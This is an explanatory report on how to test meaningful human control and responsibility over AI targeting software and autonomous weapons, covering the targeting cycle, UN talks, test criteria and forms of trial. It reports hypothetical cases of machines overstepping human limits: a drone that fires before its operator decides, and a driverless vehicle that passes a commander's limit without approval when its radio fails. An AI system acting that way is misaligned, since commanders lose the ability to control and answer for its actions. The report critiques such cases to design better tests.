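# Testing human control and responsibility in weapons systems with simulated scenarios and interface prototypes

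## What is being tested, and why an approval button is not proof of control

Human control over weapons means that people decide when, where and against whom an armed force uses violence. Apart from mines and traps, weapons once did nothing until someone aimed and fired them, so the idea needed little explanation. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to search sensor data for military objects, rank them and recommend which to strike, and some weapons can select and attack a target after launch without further orders. Governments and manufacturers commonly respond to concerns about this by assuring people that a person stays in control and is responsible for the result.

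The assurance of human control is a claim about what people can do in a particular job, at a particular screen, in a limited time, so testers can check it, much as aircraft makers try out a new cockpit in a simulator. They write a simulated mission, build a prototype of the interface, put trained people in front of it and record what they notice, question, refuse and approve. They test the person and the software together, because a program that recognises tanks very well in the laboratory may still leave its operator unable to tell when it is wrong.

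### One strike from start to finish

Militaries describe an attack as a targeting cycle of finding, fixing, tracking, choosing, attacking and assessing a target. In an invented example, an air force wants to fly over farmland where the enemy has hidden a truck carrying anti-aircraft missiles.

Drones and satellites photograph several hundred square kilometres. No staff could study every image in time, so automatic target recognition (software that detects and classifies military objects in sensor data) scans them and scores each candidate. Only candidates above a set score, the decision threshold, appear on an analyst's screen as probable targets, so in practice nobody looks at the rest.

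The analyst then fixes the target by identifying it and establishing its exact position. Software may help by matching the photograph to a radar signal from the same field. When the truck drives off, a marker on the map follows it behind barns and under trees. If the marker jumps to a farm lorry at a crossroads, every later step concerns the wrong vehicle.

A commander, often with a legal adviser, then considers whether the truck is a lawful target, what a strike would do to people nearby, and whether it is allowed under the rules of engagement, the orders governing when and how a force may use weapons in a given mission. Software may already have ranked the truck against forty other targets and proposed a weapon and a time. The commander approves, and a missile flies for a few minutes, during which the operator can still divert it with some weapons. A drone then goes back to photograph the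 wreck so that an analyst can judge whether the attack worked.

The approval comes late in this sequence. The commander sees a marked vehicle on a map, with a label and perhaps a percentage. The approval screen does not have to show which objects fell below the threshold, why the vehicle was given its label, or when the marker may have slipped.

In January 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence named 26 companies that will develop decision tools for Asgard, a programme to speed up targeting by land forces, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. The contracts cover the "Decide" step of a shortened targeting cycle that the ministry calls Sense-Decide-Effect. A larger project, the Digital Targeting Web, is meant to connect weapons and other systems across all the British forces, with the first elements due in 2026. The UK Government's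 *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) describes targeting as a command process and lists speeding up decisions among the problems the ministry wants solved.

Ukraine gives an idea of how quickly strikes can occur. The UK Parliament's research office, POST, cites a Ukrainian ministry's statement that its DELTA system supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. If that self-reported figure is accurate, the peak rate was about one strike every 43 seconds, spread across many units.

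### Who acts, and who can stop it

The software in the example is a decision-support system, which finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Laurent Gisel, who heads the weapons unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), points out that designers can build autonomy into missiles and bombs as well as the drones that public debate tends to picture. In an AFP interview carried in HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, he gives two examples. Warships have defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles, while the crew oversees the system but does not approve each shot. Loitering munitions circle until they detect an enemy radar and then dive onto it. Gisel considers the risk at sea fairly limited because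 the targets have a recognisable signature. He worries more about the loitering munitions because the radar may stand on a building that civilians also use.

Soldiers and engineers describe the person's place with the image of a loop:

- With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person acts. If the commander in the example hesitates or walks away, the truck survives.
- With a human on the loop, the system proceeds unless a person stops it. If the commander hesitates, the missile launches.
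- With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation, or nobody is watching.

The same system can fall under all three headings at different times. POST noted in an earlier briefing on autonomous systems that a single system may have several operating modes, each with its own level of human input. The claim that a weapon "has a human in the loop" therefore means little unless it specifies the mode and function.

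According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 but did not publish describes current practice as human in the loop and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would be a shift from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the official was speaking about the present and the doctrine's new chapter concerns the future.

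More fundamentally, "in the loop" is an incomplete description of control because it specifies a person's position in the sequence but not what they know or how long they have to decide. It applies both to a commander who has eight seconds and sees only a coloured box and to one who has an hour, the original images and legal advice.

### Control beforehand, responsibility afterwards

Control is a person's ability, before and during a strike, to understand, refuse, change or stop it. Responsibility concerns who must answer for the strike afterwards. Accountability is the process in which a superior, a court or a parliament demands an explanation and can act on it.

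Control and formal responsibility can exist separately. An operator who approves recommendations faster than anyone could check them is formally responsible but has very little control. The engineer who set the decision threshold may have influenced the outcome far more, yet may never be named in an inquiry. A test that examines only control or only signatures will miss this mismatch.

Such questions can be hard to settle after a real strike. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times. The building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but a wall was built between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016, and the school had its own website. US military investigators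 have said that American forces probably carried out the strike. More than 120 members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether its AI-assisted targeting software, the Maven Smart System, had identified the school as a target. The Pentagon had still not released its findings when Military Times reported on the strike in September.

The Minab school bombing has not been proven to be an AI error, but outsiders do know something about the pace of the targeting work. *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, quotes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials said that staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets, and that work which took weeks or months in earlier conflicts took days. There was an approval step, but its existence does not show whether the people who carried it out had any real chance of learning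 that one of the buildings had become a school.

### Where the demand came from, and where the UN talks stand

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British organisation that works on the harm weapons cause. It introduced the term in 2013, in response to the UK government's assurance that its weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 wanted to know what such control would consist of. The demand, as this field now understands it, is that people keep enough understanding, time and power over a use of force for it to count as their decision. "Meaningful" is there to exclude the person who presses a button without knowing what it will do. (The organisation took its name from the article of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to examine the lawfulness of new weapons.)

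States have never agreed on a definition. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In September 2026, the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards from a proposed framework, according to a Washington Post report relayed by IANS in *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). One of these safeguards, probably the most important for decision-support systems, required humans to review targets selected by AI.

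The convention's members met again in Geneva in November. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, described the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At about 2 a.m. the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m., after Russian objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

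Delegates agreed to two more years of talks without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). An expert group will draft an instrument and recommend its legal status. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that a binding protocol remains possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had called for negotiations a month earlier in a General Assembly committee.

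No treaty will give testers a passing standard until 2028 at the earliest, so they must write and defend their own criteria. One starting point is Article 36's later work, which breaks control down into elements.

### Why people are asking for tests now

On 16 September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." According to Military Times, she said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or means to challenge the system's recommendation. She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems at once could spot a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm. She also said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

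Mysyshyn also said that a test should examine, among other things, bias, reliability, the protection of civilians, realistic time pressure, whether operators can interrupt the system, and whether someone can trace a decision afterwards. Another witness, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that statistical AI can give very different outputs after small changes in its input, so a good result on one set of images does not guarantee a good result on the next. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who also testified, cautioned against blaming the machine for everything. He said that AI can help staff verify intelligence, and that if commanders have decided in advance how much civilian harm they will accept, the software works within a limit that people set.

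The commission opened with a story from Kirkuk in 2004. An American squad leader, Nick Ellison, came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He caught one man's eye, saw panic, and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. The case is useful to test designers because Ellison's decision depended on the expression on a man's face. A system that reported only "vehicle, two persons, automatic weapon" would have been accurate, but a person relying on that report alone would have had little reason to wait.

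Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the same hearing that information about military AI has often come from reporters and whistleblowers. Two months later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, revealed British Ministry of Defence slides with the phrase "autonomous by default, human by exception". The slides appear to come from a March 2026 industry day on the Digital Targeting Web. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, by Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, also cites slides from that event.

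The phrase "human by exception" comes from a slide for suppliers and is not policy. The ministry's public position is that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement", though defence officials were already considering in June whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). Read literally, "human by exception" means that a person sees only the cases that the system, or a rule inside it, refers to them. Control then depends on how good that rule is, and on whether the person can notice when a case that should have been referred was not. A trial with operators can provide evidence on both points, which an official assurance cannot settle.

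### The test in outline

Such a trial starts with written criteria that are specific enough to test. "The operator stays in control" is too vague, so the testers might instead write "the operator can find out within thirty seconds why the software marked this vehicle." They then write a scenario in which the criteria matter. In the missile truck example, they might make the marker move to the farm lorry at the crossroads. This is a seeded error, a wrong machine output that testers include deliberately to see whether anyone catches it.

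The prototype interface has to respond as the real one would and hide the same information. If the finished product will show a percentage and no source image, a prototype that shows a photograph beside each target tests a different product. The test operators should have similar training, workload and fatigue to the people who will do the job. An engineer who knows where the error is cannot stand in for an analyst in the ninth hour of a shift, who may well show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it.

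During the run, the testers record what appeared on the screen, what each operator opened, how long they looked, what they asked and what they did. They also use the record to assess responsibility, since someone who was not there should be able to work out from it who knew what when the strike went ahead.

Finally, people who did not build the system judge the results against the criteria, using a pass mark they set before seeing any results. Suppose eleven of twelve operators approve the strike on the farm lorry within ten seconds, and none of them opens the tracking history. Although the button worked every time, the claim of human control has failed for that screen, workload and mission.

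## Criteria for control and responsibility that a test can observe

Lawyers, philosophers and military researchers have proposed several accounts of meaningful human control that testers can draw criteria from. They wrote mainly for diplomats, who needed a principle, so testers have to turn each account into something they can observe or count.

The oldest account is Article 36's, which has three elements. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, summarises them in an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy:

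- **Information.** The operator and the planners need to know enough about the target area, why the software suggested this object, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do immediately and in the longer term.
- **Positive action.** A human operator has to do something to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

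Trabucco objects to all three elements. She argues that the law of armed conflict already obliges commanders to gather the information, that requiring a human action gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive, and that accountability comes after the attack and does not change how the system behaves. Her objections are strongest against the idea that the three elements create a new legal standard. They matter less for testing, because a test criterion does not have to be new. If commanders already have a legal duty to inform themselves, that is a good reason to test whether they can do so from the screen.

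### What the operator has to know

Testers can check the information element by stopping the simulation just before the approval, blanking the screen and asking the operator about the surroundings, the reason for the recommendation, the purpose of the strike and the effects of the weapon. In the missile truck example, an operator who explains the recommendation with "the software gave it 91 per cent" has only repeated the output. The design is at fault if the real reason was nowhere on the interface, but if it was there and the operator did not open it, the cause may be training, workload or misplaced trust.

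In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, legal scholar Jonathan Kwik combined earlier definitions into five facets: awareness, weaponeering (choosing a suitable weapon and settings), context control (limiting the circumstances in which the weapon operates), predictability and accountability. Awareness informs the choice of weapon and the limits on its use. Awareness and context control allow people to predict what the weapon will do, and accountability depends on the other four facets.

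This order helps testers find where a failure began. If the operator never learned that the software confuses farm lorries with missile launchers, a better abort button would not have saved the lorry. Kwik lists three ways in which awareness breaks down, and each needs its own check:

- For ignorance of the system, testers can question operators about its known weaknesses before the run.
- For automation bias, they can seed an error.
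- For poor awareness of the situation, they can ask what else is near the target.

A simple test can also measure predictability. Operators look at a set of images and write down which objects they expect the software to flag and which they expect it to miss. If their predictions are no more accurate than chance, they do not know the software well enough to supervise it.

The way a display presents information can sway even a well-informed operator. Trabucco suggests that a display reporting a 95 per cent probability that a target is an enemy may produce a different response from one that stresses the 5 per cent probability that it is not, although both give the same information. Testers can show each version to a matched group of operators. If the two groups approve strikes at clearly different rates, whoever chose the wording partly controls the decision.

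### What the operator has to do

Testers can easily check whether a weapon requires positive action from its operator by leaving the controls alone and seeing whether it fires. Trabucco describes a hypothetical drone that would fail this test. It requests permission to strike a vehicle fifteen seconds before the vehicle enters a residential area, then fires with one second left while the operator is still deciding, killing six noncombatants.

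Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, do not count pressing a button without understanding as meaningful human control. Testers therefore need evidence that the press expressed a decision, as well as evidence that the system waited for it.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* gives the person three roles. As a fail-safe actor, the person stops a malfunction from harming civilians. As an accountability attractor, the person meets the conditions for criminal responsibility if the weapon breaks the law. As a moral agency enactor, the person makes sure a machine does not decide who lives or dies.

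The fail-safe role is the easiest to test. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that people and machines make different kinds of mistakes. Researchers have made image recognition software mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. So even if software made fewer errors than soldiers, a person could still catch some that no soldier would make. Testers should include errors that a trained person recognises at a glance, such as a school bus labelled as a missile launcher. Operators who have the photograph and still approve the strike are not working as a fail-safe. If they fail only on a blur that experts cannot identify either, the result is weak evidence about the human role.

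Moral agency is much harder to observe. The philosopher Robert Sparrow holds that killing someone, even in war, must be compatible with acknowledging them as a person, and that this acknowledgment is missing when nobody decides whether they should die. Another philosopher, Susanne Burri, argues that a machine following its program no more disrespects an enemy soldier than a lion disrespects its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that she reduces the decision to kill to a check on whether the target is legitimate.

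No experiment will settle that dispute, but testers can look for signs that nobody made a decision. They can ask operators who they thought was in the vehicle and what would have led them to hold fire. An operator who cannot name anything that would have stopped them was probably approving targets without deciding on each one. A good answer is weaker evidence that the operator did decide, because people can think of reasons afterwards.

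### Whether the strike follows human reasons

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control that do not require an operator at the controls. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under the tracing condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its use.

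Testers can examine tracking by rerunning a mission with one fact changed. In one rerun, a bus full of passengers stops beside the targeted missile truck. A commander who wants to spare civilians now has a reason to wait, so the strike should not go ahead as before. In another rerun, only the colour of a barn roof changes, and the outcome should stay the same. The system here includes its operators, so it may still track human reasons when the software overlooks the bus, provided the operator sees the bus and refuses the strike. Testers should record the software's output and the operator's decision separately to find out which responded to the change.

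Under Johannes Himmelreich's "robust tracking control", which Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that the outcome occurs in all relevantly similar situations where the commander gives it and in none where the commander does not. Testers can approximate this by repeating the same order in scenarios with different weather, traffic and enemy decoys.

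"Relevantly similar" is hard to apply because the commander has to judge whether the real battlefield matches the one they had in mind. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that confidence in this judgement falls as the scene becomes more cluttered. A high success rate therefore applies only to the kinds of variation that the testers tried, which should include some that the commander does not expect.

Tracing and accountability depend on what people knew. As Amoroso and Tamburrini explain, criminal responsibility for a war crime requires intent or knowledge. After a bizarre recognition error, the commander, the manufacturer, the programmers and the officials who reviewed the weapon could all plausibly say that they could not have foreseen it, and then no one would be criminally responsible. In their view, making the state pay compensation would not close this gap, because compensation and punishment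 serve different purposes. Testers should therefore use records and interviews, in a separate exercise, to establish whether at least one identifiable person knew enough about the software and the situation for that defence to fail.

### Why one standard does not fit every weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single standard of control for all weapons. The Dutch government has advocated a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control while planning the attack. That may work for a fixed target that planners have already mapped, but it works badly for targets that turn up during a mission, because the weapon has unrestrained autonomy after launch. At the other extreme, a ban on all autonomy would prohibit systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, though few people object to its use against incoming rockets. Human supervision with a veto suits such defences, but the supervisor of a fast offensive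 weapon could have no time to stop its decisions.

They propose "if-then" rules instead. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part sets one of five levels of control, which they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
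3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects and attacks, while a supervisor can override it.
5. Software selects and attacks without any human involvement after activation.

The default is one of the first two levels, unless states agree on an exception. Approval alone could be enough where planners have already chosen the target and the operator only confirms that nothing has changed. A veto could be enough for purely defensive systems that fire at objects. The fifth level is incompatible with meaningful human control, except perhaps where the limits on time and space are so narrow that a person still clearly chooses the target.

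Because the missile truck is a target of opportunity, a screen with one marked vehicle and an approval button would not meet this default. A ranked list of forty targets appears to meet the second level, but only if operators actually choose among them. To check this, testers can put the best target fourth on the list and count how many operators find it. If nearly all of them pick the first target instead, the list works like an approval button.

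The "if" part also limits what a result can prove. A trial on the open sea, where there are no civilians, provides little evidence about a town. For example, an early version of Britain's Brimstone missile could only search for targets by itself. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person select the target with a laser.

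### Control spread over time and several people

So far the criteria have mostly concerned one operator close to the moment of attack. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, regard this as too narrow. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), they describe control as emerging from many interactions between people and machines. They cite an analysis that divides the path to an attack into 24 stages, beginning with the political decision to go to war.

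They distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise as it arises. Prior control gives people time to think but less accurate information, while real-time control gives them current information but may leave no time to consider it. They recommend making moral decisions as early as possible and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. A trial that follows this view has to include the planner who drew the boundaries of the search area and the engineer who set the decision threshold. It also has to check whether the operator knew about those decisions and whether anyone noticed when the assumptions behind them stopped being true.

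Van Diggelen and colleagues propose three measures:

- Experienced control is how far people feel in control, according to questionnaires and interviews.
- Moral ability is whether they had the expertise, time and awareness of the situation to decide well.
- Values evaluation is whether the team's behaviour matched their moral values, which testers can explore by asking them afterwards whether the decisions were appropriate.

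The researchers tested an early design with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town where unarmed, dog-shaped robots searched for victims of an explosion. Some soldiers valued control but did not want to approve large numbers of robot actions to get it. The soldiers also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. Feedback from eight people on an early design cannot establish a general rule, but it suggests that more approval requests may not bring more control.

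Experienced control is a risky criterion on its own, because an operator who trusts faulty software may feel perfectly in control. Testers should compare it with moral ability. The most worrying result is probably high confidence combined with poor knowledge, since an operator like this sees no reason to ask for help.

### Command in place of control

Some researchers think control is the wrong demand to make of machines that have to act out of contact. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that constant supervision needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and gives up the speed that armies want from autonomy. Armies already handle this problem with people through mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the desired result and the limits, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues want to treat machines similarly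 and keep the human commander accountable.

In one fictional example, a driverless vehicle has to take an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour without a reply, and the commander approves this once contact returns.

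Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success because the vehicle served the mission's purpose, but a tester could reasonably count it as a failure because the vehicle passed a limit without hearing from the person who set it. The order did not cover radio failure. The decision is easy to sympathise with when the cargo is a wounded soldier, but the same reasoning would be alarming in a vehicle searching for people to attack. Under this model, a test should measure whether the orders cover foreseeable trouble, whether the machine stays within them, and whether it stops or reports at the right point. Testers should deliberately cut communications in some runs.

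The commander also needs to know how the machine has interpreted the order. Armies check a human subordinate's interpretation with a back brief, in which the subordinate explains in detail how they intend to carry out the mission. Madison and colleagues treat such briefings as one way commanders maintain control today. A machine could produce a back brief too, and testers could plant a misunderstanding in it to see whether the commander notices. Testers could not yet measure well whether the machine "understood" anything. Hepworth and colleagues concede that existing research measures shared understanding only from the human side.

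Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, had earlier suggested recording the commander's decisions in a document called an advance control directive. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. The military version would describe the machine's abilities and the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out, the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also cover safety, the recovery of damaged equipment and record-keeping.

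Commanders would prepare the directive in simulations that run at a human pace. The simulations would slow down software that defends a network in milliseconds and speed up an undersea patrol that lasts weeks. Devitt holds that commanders are responsible only if they decide freely, know the circumstances and can act on their intentions. A commander who signs the directive after receiving selective information does not meet these conditions, so testers should examine the signature, what the commander saw and how well the commander reasoned.

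Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging. Ample evidence shows that care directives have little connection with the outcomes that matter, partly because illness rarely develops as people imagined. She replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it will not change its mind. These differences help ensure that the machine follows the directive, but do little about situations that nobody foresaw. A fair test would present the commander with new situations after the directive is signed, and ask what the machine will do and what it should do. Testers would then count how often the directive gives no answer, or one that the commander rejects.

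### Weapons with nobody in control at the moment of attack

A 2025 article in *Ethics and Information Technology* argued that weapons can be permissible without human control at the time of the attack. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that few people would say a guided torpedo makes a moral decision when it hits the ship its crew chose. They are less sure about a mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain type of ship, or an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. It becomes harder to say that a person made the decision as the machine gets more room to interpret its orders.

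According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, Burri, who defends autonomous weapons, thinks the concern about responsibility largely disappears if a conscientious commander uses the weapon only where they can identify conditions that make killing permissible. A test based on this view might measure how often the weapon hits the wrong target under the stated conditions, whether commanders can recognise those conditions, and how long the conditions last. It would not need to measure an operator's reaction time.

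The last measurement is probably the hardest to pass. Israel's Harpy NG, a loitering munition that hunts radars, can search for up to nine hours. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that civilians may arrive in that time, or the enemy may move a radar next to a school. If a simulation based on real traffic showed that the first civilian vehicle usually enters the area after forty minutes, a nine-hour flight would fail even by the standard of people who see no need for a human at the moment of attack, while a ten-minute flight might pass.

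### One criterion worked in full

To test the criterion "the operator can refuse", testers need to know whether the interface lets the operator refuse, how much time the operator has to do so, what a refusal does, and how often operators refuse when the machine is wrong. The figures below are invented.

The testers first measure how long operators need to check a target. Under no time pressure, trained operators open the source image and the tracking history of a missile truck and compare them. The slowest takes fifty seconds. If the mission allows only twenty seconds for each decision, the criterion is already unmet before the main trial begins, because the operators don't have time to find a good reason to refuse.

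Next, the testers press "refuse" and check that the strike stops. The refusal has not worked if the same recommendation returns a minute later, or if the system passes it to a colleague without mentioning the first operator's objection. The testers also compare how much effort it takes to approve and to refuse. If approving takes one click and refusing requires a written explanation to a superior, the design pushes people towards approval.

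Then come the rates. Twelve operators each receive ten recommendations, two of which are wrong, which makes 24 wrong and 96 correct recommendations in total. Before the trial, the testers decide that operators must refuse at least 22 of the wrong ones and no more than 15 of the correct ones. They need both limits, because someone who refuses everything would catch every error and be useless. If the operators refuse 18 wrong recommendations and 10 correct ones, they can clearly tell the difference, but six bad strikes have still gone ahead and the criterion has failed. If they refuse 22 wrong ones and 80 correct ones, they have met the first limit mostly by distrusting the software altogether. (Signal detection theory has formulas for separating this kind of general caution from real discrimination.)

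Finally, the testers should look at the six strikes that went ahead. If the operators never opened the tracking history, they may have trusted the software too much or felt too rushed to check. If they opened it and missed the jump to the farm lorry, the display may be unclear.

The table applies the same approach to the other criteria. Testers should justify each pass mark by the harm that a mistake could do.

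| Criterion | Observable sign | Evidence needed | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator knows why the software chose the target | The operator names the image features or sensor data behind the label | Answers given when testers stop the simulation | Most operators can only repeat the label or percentage |
| The operator can predict the software | The operator forecasts what it will flag and miss | Forecasts written down before the software shows its results | The forecasts are no better than guesses |
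| The weapon waits for a person, where the rules require approval | Nothing fires while the operator does nothing | Runs with a silent operator or a broken connection | The weapon fires in any of these runs |
| The operator can refuse | The operator stops wrong strikes and approves correct ones in the time available | Time needed for a full check; effect of a refusal; refusal rates for wrong and correct recommendations | Too little time for the check, a refusal that does not stop the strike, or a refusal rate outside either limit |
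| A person chooses the target | Operators pick a lower-ranked target when it is better | Runs in which the best target is not at the top of the list | Nearly everyone takes the first item |
| The strike follows human reasons | The outcome changes when a bus arrives but not when a roof changes colour | Paired runs that differ in one fact | The strike goes ahead despite the bus |
| Earlier decisions still apply | Someone notices when a planning assumption stops being true | Planning records; changes introduced after planning | The attack proceeds on an outdated assumption |
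| The machine stays within its orders | It stops or reports at the limit the commander set | Written orders; machine logs; runs without communications | It passes a limit when the orders did not allow this |
| Someone can answer for the strike | An identifiable person knew the software's limits and the situation | Logs, training records and interviews | Everyone involved can truthfully say that they could not have known |

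## Choosing the form of test and writing the scenario

A lawyer can check in a manual whether a weapon is supposed to wait for approval, but measuring how often operators refuse a wrong recommendation requires a trial with them. The table lists six forms of test that testers can choose from, ordered from least to most realistic. The costs are rough estimates because testing one screen is far cheaper than testing a whole headquarters.

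| Form | Rough cost | Criteria it can inform | Criteria it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review: experts read designs, manuals and orders | One person for a few weeks | Whether the rules require a person's approval; who has to answer for what; what the system records | Anything about what operators notice or do |
| Static view: designers draw the screen | Days or weeks of design work | Whether the information an operator needs has a place on the screen | Whether operators find it in time; whether a refusal stops the strike |
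| Table-top exercise: experts talk through a written scenario | Weeks of preparation and a day or two of the participants' time | Which decisions people should keep; whether orders cover foreseeable trouble | Speed, attention and automation bias |
| Interactive prototype: users try a working model of the screen | Weeks or months of programming, and a few users | How long a full check takes; whether users can find the reason for a recommendation and refuse it | How often busy, tired operators catch errors |
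| Operator simulation: trained people work through a timed mission | Months of work, and a dozen or more trained operators | Refusal rates, awareness of the situation, automation bias | Faults in real sensors and radios; the fear and exhaustion of war |
| Field exercise: crews use real equipment on a range or at sea | Vehicles, crews, fuel and safety staff, often for weeks | Whether control holds up with real equipment, weather and radio trouble | How operators handle rare errors, because few armies can afford many runs |

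It makes sense to start with the design documents and pay for more realistic tests only if the system has passed so far. If the documents show that a missile launches when nobody answers, although the rules require approval, the system has already failed and nobody needs to book a simulator. Passing the cheaper tests proves much less than failing them, because a tired operator may still miss an error despite a sensible manual and a well-drawn screen.

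### Reviewing the documents

A document review can begin before anyone has built the system. Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022), in *Case Study*, reviewed an imagined command system for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. One person would use it to direct many uncrewed vehicles at once. They based it on Allied IMPACT, a research system that Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States developed together. They added features they expected in a future product, including software that monitors the operator's eyes and voice and takes over tasks when the operator seems overloaded.

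The reviewers followed *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a 2021 guide that covers 20 topics under the headings of responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. They read the project's final report and the operators' training manual, interviewed experts, watched a demonstration of Allied IMPACT, and then went through the topics one by one to look for ethical risks. The work took one person about eight weeks.

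Gaetjens and colleagues recommended that the Australian military work out when operators and commanders are accountable for decisions made with AI, train them accordingly, and set rules for the data behind the software. They did not have time to examine existing policies thoroughly, so some of these rules may already have existed. Their questions for developers are probably more useful to testers. They ask whether an overloaded operator is still accountable for a decision if the software hid details it depended on. They also ask about operators of Allied IMPACT, who give orders by choosing a "play", a ready-made task such as searching an area, and whether they are to blame for a poor result if the menu did not offer a better option.

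The review could not answer these questions, because nobody operated the imagined system. The reviewers also wrote seven scenarios about the system's risks but did not test them. They judged the method comprehensive and effective, but Devitt had co-written the method, so an outside reviewer's opinion would carry more weight.

A review for the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), the European programme behind the demonstrator in the next section, had a similar limit. FCAS Forum's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in FCAS* reports that the reviewers applied a European Commission expert group's checklist for trustworthy AI to one planned use. They found the checklist fully applicable and concluded that designers must define human control and build it in at the main design points. These findings do not show whether a pilot could exercise that control.

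### Drawing the screen

A static view of an interface makes its design concrete enough to criticise. In *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), seven specialists from the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB drew interfaces for three missions. In the first, a submarine may have met an enemy warship.

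In the second, an airborne camera monitors the land around a military camp. The software detects a group of people approaching but cannot determine whether they are playing, running or digging. The screen shows that more information is needed, so the officer turns on two close-up cameras. One shows children at play, and the software recommends asking the local police to lead them away. The other shows armed people on a truck heading for the camp, and the software recommends stronger measures.

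The third mission takes place in a city, where the operator questions an AI assistant in a chat window. An enemy armoured vehicle has stopped beside a school. The operator asks whether it is an eligible target, and the assistant answers no. Meanwhile, an enemy convoy is crossing a bridge, which is protected infrastructure. The assistant predicts that the convoy will become a valid target once it passes a certain point. When it does, the operator "verifies this and approves the target".

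With these drawings, a reviewer can check that the camp officer has access to live pictures and to the features behind the threat assessment. They can also spot a gap in the convoy case, where the description does not explain what the operator verifies or how. If the operator only rereads the assistant's message, the approval adds no further check.

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB claim that following the current rules of engagement and standard procedures "guarantees informed decisions" in the camp. They report no trial with operators, and drawings cannot support such a guarantee. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) argues that an interface is an effective means of control only if people can achieve their goals with it and have had enough training. She also warns that displays meant to explain the AI can make the operator's job more complicated. The designers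 would have to watch officers use the camp interface to find out whether its bar charts help them or waste their time.

### Talking through a mission

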